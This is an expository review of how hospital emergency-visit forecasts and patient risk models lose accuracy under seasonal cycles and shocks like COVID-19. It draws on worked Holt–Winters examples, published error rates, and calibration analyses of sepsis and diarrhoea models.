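The smoothing weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much the newest count matters compared with the old estimate. With an α of 0.3, the new level is 30% the latest count, adjusted for the season, and 70% the level the method had predicted. Another version multiplies by the seasonal terms instead of adding them, which suits departments whose seasonal swings grow with the number of visits.

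### Errors when visits fall and when they return

Suppose a department normally has 200 visits a day and an epidemic cuts this to 120. The weight on the level is 0.3, and the trend and seasonal terms are fixed at zero.

| Day | Forecast | Actual visits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 176 | 120 | 56 |
| 3 | 159 | 120 | 39 |
| 4 | 147 | 120 | 27 |

Each error is 70% of the one before, and on the seventh day it drops below 10. If visits later jump back to 200, after the level has settled at 120, the forecast is too low by the same amounts: 80 on the first day, then 56, 39 and 27. So the department has too many staff at the start of the event and too few at the end, when patients who put off care may be coming back.

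These forecasts are for the following day. A hospital that sets its rota three weeks ahead would plan for 200 visits on each of the first 21 days, and its errors would start to shrink only on day 22.

Letting the trend update can make a long-range forecast much worse. With a β of 0.1, one week at 120 visits a day leaves the level at about 116 and the trend at about −5.6 visits a day. The forecast for three weeks later is then slightly below zero. Forecasters often damp the trend at longer ranges to prevent such errors.

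The event's effect lasts longest in the seasonal terms. If the same department uses monthly data, counted as average visits per day, and visits fall to 120 in April, the level drops to 176. With a γ of 0.3, the April term changes from 0 to 0.3 × (120 − 176) ≈ −17. By the following April the level has returned to 200, but the forecast is 183. The method corrects each month's term only once a year, so the forecast for the April after that would still be about 13 too low. A three-month lockdown distorts three of the twelve terms in this way.

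### Four departments before, during and after the pandemic

Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume*, measured such errors in three adult emergency departments and one paediatric department in the same American region. Together the four had about 250,000 visits a year before the pandemic. The researchers forecast monthly visits with four methods: simple smoothing without seasonal terms, Microsoft Excel's seasonal forecasting function, and two versions of Holt–Winters, one using 12 months of history and the other 24.

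| MAPE | March 2018 – January 2020 | February 2020 – February 2022 | March 2022 – April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four departments | 3.88% | 15.21% | 6.45% |
| Paediatric department | 6.42% | 25.18% | 12.34% |
| Three adult departments | 3.03% | 11.89% | 4.48% |
| *Adult departments by method:* | | | |
| Simple smoothing | 5.01% | 12.99% | 5.57% |
| Excel, seasonal | 2.18% | 16.69% | 4.26% |
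| Holt–Winters, 12 months | 2.36% | 8.92% | 4.11% |
| Holt–Winters, 24 months | 2.59% | 8.93% | 3.98% |

The main text gives 6.42%, 25.18% and 12.34% as the paediatric department's figures. The abstract is easy to misread, because it gives them both as the top of the range across sites and in a sentence that also mentions the adult departments. The published overall figure of 3.88% confirms the main text, since it is the mean of three departments at 3.03% and one at 6.42%.

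Mean absolute percentage error rose about 3.9-fold during the pandemic in both the adult and paediatric departments. The largest adult department had over 100,000 visits a year, or more than 8,300 a month, so its average error rose from about 200 visits a month (2.4%) before the pandemic to about 830 (10%) during it. Napoli and colleagues consider an error of about 10% too large for managers to tolerate, and no better than an experienced manager's own estimate.

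The paediatric department's errors may have been larger because children's visits probably depend more than adults' visits do on respiratory infections and schools, both of which changed abruptly in 2020. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the paediatric department had nearly 55,000 visits a year and one adult department with only 33,000 had smaller errors.

Forecast accuracy recovered only partly. In the last 14 months, MAPE was still about one and a half times its earlier level in the adult departments and nearly twice its earlier level in the paediatric one. The researchers had set 5.8% as the largest acceptable error. Forecasts for the adult departments stayed within this limit in 49% of months during the pandemic and 71% afterwards, while those for the paediatric department did so in 17% and 23%.

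The differences between methods are consistent with distorted seasonal terms. Simple smoothing, which has no seasonal terms, was only 11% worse after the pandemic than before it. Excel's seasonal function was the most accurate method for the adult departments before the pandemic and the least accurate during it, and its error afterward was nearly twice the original. All three seasonal methods were still more accurate than simple smoothing after the pandemic. Part of their loss of accuracy may also reflect real changes in seasonal patterns, because later waves of COVID-19 did not come at regular times of year.

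The fourfold rise may be somewhat overstated. The article lists monthly counts only from March 2018, yet three of the four methods use 24 months of history. Either the researchers also had older counts, or some of the early forecasts were for months whose counts the method had already used. In the second case, accuracy before the pandemic would look better than it was. The drop in visits also raised MAPE by itself, because MAPE divides each error by the actual count.

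*Can we accurately forecast non-elective bed occupancy and admissions in the NHS?* reports that forecasts at one English trust also lost accuracy when the pandemic began. The long-run trend can change too. In *Shifting patterns in emergency department attendance*, attendance grew by 3.4% a year before the first lockdown and by only 0.2% a year afterwards. A model that kept the old growth rate would overestimate attendance by about 10% after three years, even if it started from the right level.

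### Event variables

One remedy is to tell the model when the event happened. The forecaster adds an indicator E that equals 1 on affected days and 0 on all others:

yₜ = trendₜ + seasonₜ + δEₜ + random variation

In the example above, the model could then assign the drop of 80 visits to δ, leaving the level at 200 and the seasonal terms unchanged.

*Handling Shocks*, a guide to Facebook's open-source forecasting program Prophet, shows how to account for shocks in a forecast, using pedestrian counts from Melbourne. With default settings, Prophet treated the city's lockdowns and the rebounds after them as part of the trend, and its forecast for 2022 was, according to the guide, too optimistic. Entering the four lockdowns as one-off holidays gave a more moderate forecast. The guide also fits separate weekly patterns for the periods before and after March 2020, and the busiest day shifts from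 Friday in the first to Saturday in the second. It doesn't compare any of these forecasts with later counts, so it doesn't show that the technique improves accuracy.

An event variable is most useful after the event. When the first lockdown began, no hospital had data to estimate δ. An estimate from one event may also fit the next one badly, as it would have in the Florida hurricanes of 2004.

Forecasters also have to decide when the event ended. Di Domenico, Wohlfender and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting tool of hospital demand during heat periods*, forecast summer visits to the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, with a model that includes a shift in level for 2020–2022. Elsewhere they assume that demand returned to its earlier level from 2022 onwards. These statements seem inconsistent about whether the event included 2022, the year on which they tested the forecasts.

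Direct comparisons are not encouraging. *A Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Forecasting Models* used daily visits to one urban teaching hospital in 2019 and 2020. Holt–Winters was more accurate for short-term forecasts than every model that included lockdowns and climate. A neural network was best at longer ranges. However, the models had only one normal year of data from which to learn seasonal patterns.

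Even information about scheduled events may improve forecasts only slightly. In *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding*, adding federal holidays and football games to the model cut the average error in forecasts of the waiting-room count six hours ahead from 4.26 patients to 4.24.

### Weather, virus surveillance and mobility

Forecasters test weather more often than any other outside signal, and results differ by place. Weather data improved a model in the northeastern United States, as *Weather information improves a predictive model of emergency department arrivals* found, but made no significant difference in Mallorca. Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, attribute the Mallorca result to the island's weather, which is so mild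 and regular that the date is already a good substitute for it.

In Bern, Di Domenico and colleagues estimate that a day with a mean temperature of around 25 °C leads to about six more visits than a day at 15 °C, an increase of 3%. Including temperature in the model reduced the typical error for weeks averaging above about 20 °C but barely changed it over all summer weeks. A signal of a rare event should help mainly during that event, and an average over the whole summer hides this benefit. The errors stayed about the same when the researchers replaced the measured temperatures of summer 2022 with the forecasts available at the time.

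Extra inputs can also make forecasts worse. Crisafulli and colleagues added calendar and population data to a seasonal ARIMA model trained on the preceding 365 days. They measured error by SMAPE, a variant of MAPE that divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual count. For morning shifts 28 days ahead, the extra data raised SMAPE from 8.5% to 30.2%. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model treated chance variation in its training year as a lasting pattern.

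An outside signal can help plan next month's rota only if it is forecast too. The Mallorca model includes tourist numbers, which it estimates partly from the latest monthly count and partly from the previous year's count for the following month. For a date in April 2020, the estimate would have relied partly on the count from May 2019, before the pandemic.

Positive virus tests in a community may rise before emergency visits do, and mobility data from phones could show a lockdown or an evacuation on its first day. Neither the Mallorca nor the Bern model includes such data, so their results don't show whether it would help. In the closest evidence, a 2019 study by Tideman, Santillana and colleagues that Napoli and colleagues cite, internet search data improved daily forecasts before the pandemic. To be used in Prophet, an outside signal must cover the same place as the forecast, and forecasters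 must either control it or be able to predict it much better than the visits themselves. Mobility data could meet these conditions for tomorrow's shift but are unlikely to for a rota three weeks away, because forecasters can't tell from today's movements when the next lockdown will start.

### Resetting after a change point

A change point is a date on which a series moves to a new level. A forecaster who believes one has occurred can reset the level to the latest counts, or raise α for a while so that older counts lose weight faster. In the example of 200 and 120 visits, a reset after the second day removes the error on the third.

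Adjusting the forecast to the latest visit counts works badly for a short event. Visits to the Virginia hospitals averaged 670 a day before Hurricane Isabel, fell to 359 on the day of landfall and rose to 905 the next day. A forecast left at 670 would have been 235 too low for that next day. Holt–Winters with an α of 0.3 would have lowered the forecast to 577, which was 328 too low, and a full reset to 359 would have been 546 too low. The fastest adjustment would therefore have given the largest error, but this arithmetic covers only one storm and ignores weekdays, so it doesn't test a forecasting system.

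A high α also makes forecasts less accurate in ordinary weeks, because they follow random variation. If daily counts vary independently around a constant level, the typical forecast error is √(2/(2 − α)) times the unavoidable daily variation. The error is therefore about 8% larger than that variation when α is 0.3 and 29% larger when α is 0.8.

The best evidence for rapid forgetting comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In *Forecasting Emergency Department Capacity Constraints for COVID Isolation Beds*, Drysdale, Singh and Goldenberg (2020) forecast the number of patients in its emergency department for each of the next 24 hours. The department had 47 isolation beds, and a warning would give managers time to call in doctors or convert wards. When patient numbers fell in March 2020, a regression model trained on all data since June 2018 made larger errors, even though the numbers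 varied less than before. Its forecasts were systematically too high, and it became worse at distinguishing busy hours from quiet ones. A version that gave more weight to nearby observations did better.

A more flexible method, Gaussian process regression, did best. It explained about 85% of the variation in patient numbers when trained on one to three days of data, about 80% with one to two weeks, and only about 65% with one to two months. However, the researchers retrained the model every night starting from the previous day's settings, and starting from scratch instead lowered its performance by about 7.5 percentage points. The best version therefore used only a few days of patient counts but kept settings learned from earlier data. It also predicted hourly patient numbers, which follow a strong daily cycle that a model can learn from a few days of data, whereas three days is too short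 to learn how winter affects them.

*Forecasting admissions in psychiatric hospitals before and during Covid-19* reports a similar result for longer forecast ranges. Models that forecast week by week adjusted to the pandemic faster than yearly ones. The study suggests using both, with the yearly model for early planning.

Discarding old data leaves the model with fewer winters to learn from. *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations* (2026) analysed 485 days of visits to a Romanian hospital. One of its two models used Prophet with weekly but not yearly seasonality. A hospital that discarded its data from before mid-2020 would have had just as little history in late 2021, all of it from the pandemic.

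### Leaving out the event

The opposite approach is to keep the old pattern and ignore data from the event. In Holt–Winters, the forecaster stops updating the model until the event ends. The forecast is wrong throughout the event, but it is right again when visits return to normal, and the event doesn't distort the seasonal terms.

Whether skipping updates reduces the total error depends on how long the event lasts. Suppose visits fall by D for n days and then return fully. If updates are skipped, the errors add up to nD. If updates continue, there are errors while the forecast adjusts down and again while it adjusts back up, and with an α of 0.3 these add up to 2D(1 − 0.7ⁿ)/0.3.

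| Length of event, with D = 80 | Total error without updates | Total error with updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80 | 160 |
| 3 days | 240 | 350 |
| 5 days | 400 | 444 |
| 6 days | 480 | 471 |
| 14 days | 1,120 | 530 |

Skipping is better for events of up to five days, and updating is better for longer ones, however large the drop. A higher α would shorten that limit. The calculation ignores any surge after the event and treats over-forecasting and under-forecasting by one patient as equally bad. It still shows why a storm and an epidemic need opposite treatment, although they can look alike at first. A hospital can also update during a long event and later refit the model without the event's data, so that the event doesn't distort next year's seasonal terms.

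To test leaving out the pandemic, Crisafulli and colleagues removed March 2020 to December 2021 from their data and trained a model on visits up to February 2018. They tested it, without retraining, on the year before the pandemic and on 2022. The model uses the calendar and population figures but no recent visit counts, so it cannot adjust by itself.

| SMAPE of the model without weather data | March 2019 – February 2020 | 2022 |
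|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| Afternoon shift | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| Night shift | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| Patients aged 75 and over, whole day | 14.2% | 19.9% |

For the morning shift, the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, rose from about 18 patients to about 33. The pandemic may have caused this, but so may the age of the training data, which were about four years old by 2022, compared with one to two years in the first test. A model that does not use recent counts would have become less accurate over that time anyway. Crisafulli and colleagues conclude that hospitals should retrain as soon as they have enough data from after the pandemic. They could not do so themselves because their records ended with 2022. They also could not test their ARIMA model on that year because it needs data from the preceding 12 months, which they had removed.

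### Combined forecasts and wider intervals

A hospital that doesn't know which model will forecast best after a change can average the forecasts of several. Guo, Loh and colleagues (2025) did this in *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand*, forecasting weekly emergency admissions in Singapore from 2009 to 2018 for 16 causes of admission, up to 12 weeks ahead. For every cause and forecast horizon, simple combinations were significantly more accurate than single models in more than half of the comparisons. At longer horizons, the single models tended to drift towards the average and miss peaks and troughs more than the simple combinations did.

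These data contain no shock on the scale of COVID-19. Averaging forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but in March 2020 every model trained on earlier years would have predicted too many visits. A combination that gives more weight to the models that have recently done best might recover faster, since those that adapt quickly would soon get most of the weight. Guo and colleagues tested such a weighting, and it did slightly better than a plain average in the ordinary years they studied.

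A prediction interval gives a range instead of a single number. A 90% interval should contain the true count on nine days out of ten. Forecasters usually set its width from past errors, which makes it too narrow when the usual pattern of visits changes. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 15 visits, a 90% interval extends about 25 visits either side of the forecast. In the example of 200 and 120 visits, the true count would fall outside that interval on each of the first four days.

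Allowing for larger changes widens the forecast interval. In the Prophet guide's example, giving the program more possible change points after February 2020 and a more flexible trend hardly moves the central forecast but increases the uncertainty considerably. Di Domenico and colleagues published 50% and 90% intervals for Bern but checked only the central forecast against the actual counts, which doesn't show whether the intervals have the right width.

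A wider interval can change the staffing decision even if the central forecast stays the same. Suppose a hospital judges the delay and harm from each patient above the planned number to be three times as bad as the idle staff time from each patient below it. The best plan is then to staff for the 75th percentile of the forecast, since 3/(3 + 1) is 0.75. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 15 visits, that means planning for about 10 visits more than the central forecast. With a standard deviation of 40, it means about 27 more. In Toronto, Drysdale and colleagues similarly varied the percentile to decide when to warn that the department was about to reach a higher level of crowding. At most forecasting ranges, the model caught between 20% and 70% of these increases, depending on how many false warnings the hospital would accept.

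## How seasonal cycles affect patient risk models

A patient risk score can be wrong every winter and every summer for years without anyone noticing. It overestimates risk in one season and underestimates it in the other, so the errors cancel out in any check that pools the whole year. When a forecast of visits misses the winter rise, by contrast, the error is visible within days.

### Correct over the year, wrong in each season

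A model without the season among its inputs has to give the same risk to patients who otherwise look the same to it, with similar ages, vital signs and blood results. Suppose 10,000 such patients come in, half in winter and half in summer. If 6% of the winter patients and only 2% of the summer patients go on to have the outcome, perhaps because winter viruses make the same fever more dangerous, the single risk that best fits the year is 4%.

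| | Winter | Summer | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Predicted risk | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Expected cases | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Actual cases | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk for 5,000 winter patients, whose true risk is 6%, and for 5,000 summer patients, whose true risk is 2%. This difference between seasons is a concept shift that recurs every year. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole year, but a ward that gives extra monitoring to patients above 5% predicted risk would leave out all the winter patients. A ward with a 3% threshold would monitor all the summer patients.

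In real models, some inputs change with the season, so the average prediction rises somewhat in winter. This narrows the gap between predicted and actual risk, but a gap remains if the season adds risk that the inputs don't capture.

If winter multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, a model's predicted risks become inaccurate, but AUROC can't reveal the error because the ranking of patients stays the same. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* reports a similar problem across three epidemic waves, rather than seasons, among 1,618 patients in Barcelona. AUROC was 0.84, 0.83 and 0.79, differences that chance could explain. About 20% of patients died in each wave, but the average predicted risk rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths fell from 1.11 to 0.83.

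PPV does change with the season. The hypothetical sepsis alert described earlier had a PPV of 14% at an outcome rate of 2%. At the winter rate of 6%, its PPV would be 34%.

### Training data that cover part of a year

A model trained only on winter records would learn the 6% rate. It would do well the next winter but predict three times the true risk in summer. Training on eighteen months of data can be worse than training on twelve. If the eighteen months cover two winters and one summer, the average rate is 4.7%, which is too high for a full year.

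Frequent retraining on recent data can make seasonal errors worse. Suppose the true rate follows a smooth wave from 6% in mid-January to 2% in mid-July, and a hospital keeps resetting the model to the average rate of the last w months. Averaging flattens the wave and delays it by half the length of the window. With t as the number of months since the January peak,

predicted rate = 4% + 2% × [sin(πw/12) ÷ (πw/12)] × cos(2π(t − w/2)/12)

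If the hospital also learns outcomes a month late, the delay grows by another month.

| Training window | Range of predicted rates | Largest error, percentage points | Largest error if outcomes arrive a month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0–6.0% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2.2–5.8% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 2.7–5.3% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 4.0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The six-month window does worse than a locked model that always predicts 4%. Its predictions are lowest in mid-October, just as the respiratory season begins, and highest in mid-April. A one-month window follows the season closely but contains few outcomes. With 500 patients a month and a rate of 4%, chance alone would typically shift the estimated rate by about 0.9 percentage points, more than the error the window is meant to remove.

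### Calendar inputs

The usual way to give a model the season is to add the date as two inputs:

sin(2πd/365.25) and cos(2πd/365.25)

where d is the number of days since some fixed date. The plain day of the year would be a poor input because it jumps from 365 to 1 at New Year, when nothing about the patients has changed. The sine and cosine run smoothly through that point. A model needs both because a weighted sum of the two is a single wave that can peak on any date, and the weights set the date and the height. One such pair can describe only one peak and one trough a year, six months apart. An illness like asthma, which peaked in both February and September in the Dallas–Fort Worth data, needs a further pair that runs through two cycles a year.

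Brintz, Haaland and colleagues (2021), in *A modular approach to integrating multiple data sources into real-time clinical prediction*, tested these inputs in a model that predicts whether a child's diarrhoea has a purely viral cause, in which case antibiotics are useless. They used 3,366 cases from seven countries in Africa and Asia, collected between 2007 and 2011. Their method starts from the odds of a viral cause and multiplies them by one ratio for the child's own features and another for the season:

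updated odds = starting odds × ratio from the child's features × ratio from the season

With the child's features alone, the AUROC on the most recent fifth of the data was 0.81. Adding the sine and cosine raised it to 0.83, and adding the past rate of viral cases at the same site and time of year raised it to 0.84. Including both season and local weather made the model worse, because multiplying the ratios assumes that each source adds separate information. Weather and season largely overlap, so the model counted the same evidence twice.

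The season can matter a great deal in diagnosing the cause of acute diarrhea. *Etiological, epidemiological, and clinical features of acute diarrhea in China* describes a model that separated viral from bacterial infections and relied more on the season than on any other input. The season accounted for 37% of the total contribution, compared with 17% for age. These percentages measure how much the model relied on each input. Measuring how much accuracy the season added would require a comparison with a model that lacked it.

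The seasonal input worked less well in new patients. Garbern, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of a mobile clinical decision support system*, tested a phone version of the diarrhoea model in Bangladesh in November and December 2019 and in Mali in January and February 2020. Across the two sites, the seasonal input raised the AUROC only from 0.744 to 0.754, with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. It also made calibration worse. Calibration-in-the-large, which is 0 when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high, went from −0.21 to −0.39. This may be partly because the seasonal curves came from data at least eight years old.

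Two months per site is too short to test a seasonal input well, though, because the date hardly changes. The input then mostly raises or lowers all predictions at a site together, which affects calibration much more than ranking. A badly worded question hurt performance more than any choice of seasonal input. When nurses in Bangladesh first asked about vomiting, nearly all parents answered yes, because some counted ordinary regurgitation. Including those children cut the seasonal model's AUROC in Bangladesh from 0.71 to 0.61.

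### Epidemics at the wrong time of year

A calendar input reflects when past epidemics occurred but provides no information about the current one. During the pandemic, respiratory infections nearly disappeared in some winters and returned at other times of year. *Machine learning forecasting for COVID-19 pandemic-associated effects on paediatric respiratory infections* reports that, at a large children's hospital in England, diagnoses of influenza and of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious chest infections in infants, dropped while restrictions were in place. RSV diagnoses then rose well above the expected level in mid-to-late 2021.

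In the example of 6% and 2%, if the winter virus arrived in July, the true rate would be 6%, but a model with a perfect calendar input would still predict 2%. A model without a calendar input would predict 4%, with half the error. The calendar model would also predict 6% in the quiet winter before or after the epidemic. A calendar input therefore improves predictions in normal years but causes larger errors in abnormal ones.

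Direct measures of virus activity avoid this problem in principle. A hospital could use the share of recent tests that came back positive, which would rise in July if virus activity did. Garbern and colleagues tried a similar approach, setting the starting odds from patients seen in the previous four weeks. In Mali this gave the best AUROC of the models they tried, 0.78 compared with 0.74 for the calendar version. In Bangladesh it did worse than the calendar version, 0.63 compared with 0.71. The analyses included only 69 children in Mali and 57 in Bangladesh, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Neither site had an epidemic at an unusual time, which is when recent data should help most.

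Virus test results arrive late, and the share of positive tests also depends on whom doctors choose to test, as the blood culture shortage of 2024 showed. Weather data are easier to obtain but are a less direct signal. Brintz and colleagues found that weather data worked better than the calendar at sites the model had not trained on, probably because a seasonal curve from one country has the wrong dates for another.

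### Comparisons between seasons and months

Few studies report how a patient risk model performs by season, and most of those that do measure only how well it ranks patients by risk. In the 2023 preprint *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues examined a model that predicts death within two weeks for patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. They trained one version on patients admitted from November to February and tested it on those admitted from June to August, then did the reverse. They found no harmful shift in either direction. The same method did find harmful shifts between day and night admissions, and from community to academic hospitals.

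The method would probably have missed the error in the worked example. It runs both groups of patients through the model and tests whether the two sets of predicted risks differ. It doesn't use the outcomes, so a model that predicts 4% in both seasons passes however many patients die. Subasri and colleagues also compared AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients and would miss the same error. They also rescaled the training and test data separately, so that each input had the same average in both. If a blood value was higher in winter than in summer, this step would have removed the difference before the model received the data. Their result is good evidence that the model ranked patients about equally well in both seasons, but weak evidence that the predicted risks were right.

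In *Real-World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction Ai Model*, Ryu, Hinton and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic followed a deployed model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. Over six months at six hospitals, the monthly AUROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.83. This is reassuring for a model in daily use, but six months don't cover a full seasonal cycle, and the conference abstract doesn't report monthly calibration or PPV.

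*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used a better design for separating the season from other changes. It evaluated a University of Michigan model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. The study compared the model's performance in each month from July 2020 to June 2021 with the same month a year earlier. AUROC differed significantly only in March and May, but each year had fewer than 200 infections, or about 13 to 16 a month, so the study could detect only large differences. Comparing the same month across years also deliberately removes the seasonal effect. It can show whether a model performed worse this winter than last winter, but it would not detect a model that fails every winter.

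*Development and Internal Validation of a Clinical Risk Score for Hypovitaminosis D* reports that its outpatient score for low vitamin D ranked patients equally well in all seasons, although sunlight makes vitamin D levels strongly seasonal. But the study had the month of measurement for only 833 of 1,408 people, and the paper warns against concluding that models never need seasonal recalibration.

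There is some evidence of changes in PPV. Brown, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, published monthly results for an alert that paged the charge nurse at a Utah emergency department from April 2009 to June 2010. AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.97 in every month. The monthly figures also allow a comparison of summer with the following autumn and winter:

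| | May–August 2009 | October 2009 – January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 26,618 | 24,385 |
| Visits with severe sepsis | 91 (0.34%) | 108 (0.44%) |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 81% |
| Share of visits flagged | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| PPV | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Nurses received about 18 false sepsis alerts for each true one in summer and about 13 in the colder months, although the alert fired at nearly the same rate. A hospital that monitored only the alert rate would have barely noticed the difference. However, the difference may not be seasonal. The H1N1 influenza pandemic fell within these months, the hospital moved the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival at some point, and positive predictive value was just as high in April 2010 as in the winter. Monthly sensitivity ranged from 64% to 89%, but each month had only 17 to 29 sepsis cases, so chance alone would produce about that much variation.

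The clearest seasonal effect is in dengue, which has a much stronger cycle. Ming, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *The Diagnosis of Dengue in Patients Presenting With Acute Febrile Illness*, built a model that uses a child's age, sex and blood count to tell dengue from other fevers. Their data cover 8,100 children in southern Vietnam over about four years, 28% of whom had dengue, with more cases in the rainy season. The model was meant to help send low-risk children home safely, so the important measure was negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease. With a fixed threshold, the middle half of the 30-day periods had NPVs between 81% and 90%. For positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who do have the disease, the range was 60% to 83%. NPV was generally highest when dengue was rarest, so a child the model cleared in the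 rainy season was more likely to have dengue than one it cleared in the dry season.

Ming and colleagues then reset the threshold continually, using the previous 30 days of cases, to keep NPV at 90% or more. For patients admitted in the week after each window, the median NPV was 91%, with an interquartile range of 86% to 95%. This seasonal remedy worked fairly well, but a lower threshold flags more children without dengue. The main results give PPV only for the fixed threshold, so it is unclear how many more false alarms this causes. The test was also easier than real use would be, because each window's model had trained on data from both earlier and later years, and a hospital would have to wait for laboratory confirmation before resetting the threshold. Adding monthly national rainfall and temperature made no difference.

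The accuracy of recorded outcomes can also vary with the season. *Validating International Classification of Disease 10th Revision algorithms* tested how well diagnosis codes identify hospital patients with influenza. In every month, few patients without influenza received an influenza code. But in November and May, the codes missed more cases, and a larger share of the patients with an influenza code did not have the disease. If a hospital uses such codes to evaluate a respiratory model, part of the apparent change in the model's accuracy at the start and end of the influenza season will come from the coding.

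### Season-aware advice and how much of it has support

The dashi software charts seasonal changes in two ways. The first is a heat map of an input's values against time, in which a seasonal input appears as a band that rises and falls each year. The second plots each month as a point and places months with similar data close together. It measures similarity by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In this plot, seasonal data form loops or separate groups of warm and cold months.

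Small distances can matter on this scale. If only the outcome rate changes, from 2% to 6%, the distance is about 0.09, although the risk has tripled. In the worked example, a plot of the inputs alone would show no change, because the winter and summer patients look the same. The software can also plot the inputs separately for patients with and without the outcome, but those plots would stay the same too, because the season changes only how many patients are in each group.

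Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend that model developers sample the seasons evenly, add calendar inputs where there is a clinical reason for them, and report performance separately for each season. They reserve seasonal recalibration, thresholds and sub-models for deployed models whose performance keeps dropping at the same time of year.

Their data support only the advice on charting. The accuracy results for the Valencia emergency calls are grouped by calendar year, so they don't show whether the models did worse in winter or whether any remedy helped. Evidence for the other advice has to come from other studies. Calendar inputs improved how well the diarrhoea model ranked patients in its original data but made little difference with new patients. Ming and colleagues' moving threshold comes closest to a test of seasonal adjustment, but it was tried for only one disease and on past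 records.

Using a separate model for each season leaves each model with less training data. Of the 400 cases in the worked example, a winter model would have 300 to train on and a summer model only 100. Seasonal recalibration needs far less data because it estimates a single correction per season and keeps the rest of the model. In the example, it would multiply the odds by 1.53 in winter and 0.49 in summer. Those corrections come from past seasons, so they would fail in the same way as a calendar input if the virus arrived in July.

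## How emergencies make patient risk models err

Seasonal errors repeat every year and tend to cancel out, but an emergency can make a patient risk model err within days, and in several ways at once. The mix of patients changes, the outcome becomes more or less common, staff record different things, and a familiar symptom can point to a new disease. Nearly all measurements of these errors come from the COVID-19 pandemic. In most of them, researchers ran a model on old records, so no clinician was acting on its predictions at the time.

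### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong and colleagues counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model at 24 hospitals in four American health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case, with at most one alert per patient per day. From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the hospitals' combined daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while their number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

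Part of the increase in the share of patients with alerts would have happened even if no one's health had changed, because cancelled surgery removes patients who rarely set off a sepsis alert. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would have had alerts, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share from 9% to 14% at most. The actual share was 21%, so the emptier wards explain less than half of the rise. The other 410 alerts a day came from new patients or from patients whose scores had gone up. The number of new alerts was probably higher than 410, because some of the patients who stayed away would have set off alerts too.

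The weekly figures show that the two changes came one after the other. The last column gives what the share would have been if the number of alerts had stayed at its week 0 level.

| Weeks since first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts a day | Share with alerts | Share with alerts fixed at 921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 13.4% |
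| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 14.1% |

In the first week, the share rose only because patient numbers fell, while the number of alerts did not rise. From the second week to the fifth, patient numbers hardly changed, but alerts rose by 44%. A hospital that investigated after only one week would have missed the later rise in alerts. The share rose at most of the larger hospitals, but results at the smaller ones were more mixed.

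### Sicker patients or false alarms

Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were right. They think cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain the higher share, and point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. If they are right, many of the extra alerts may have been for patients in real danger.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), is harsher, calling the alerts at the University of Michigan "spurious". The university, one of the four systems in the alert study, paused them in April 2020. The letter attributes them to changes in patients' demographic characteristics and adds that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, but it gives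 no figures for either claim. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan is an author of both the letter and the alert study.

The letter's two explanations describe different kinds of shift. If only the demographics change, that is covariate shift, and a model can stay accurate for each patient. A change in what a fever indicates is concept shift. If a fever with fast breathing used to suggest a bacterial infection and now usually comes from a virus, a model that learned the old relation will overestimate the risk of bacterial sepsis.

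Nurses had 43% more alerts to answer, and the alert counts put rough limits on how far PPV could have fallen. If the number of correct alerts stayed the same and all 410 extra alerts were false, PPV fell to 70% of its earlier value, for example from 15% to 10.5%. It could have fallen further only if the number of correct alerts also fell. If the extra alerts were correct as often as the old ones, PPV didn't change.

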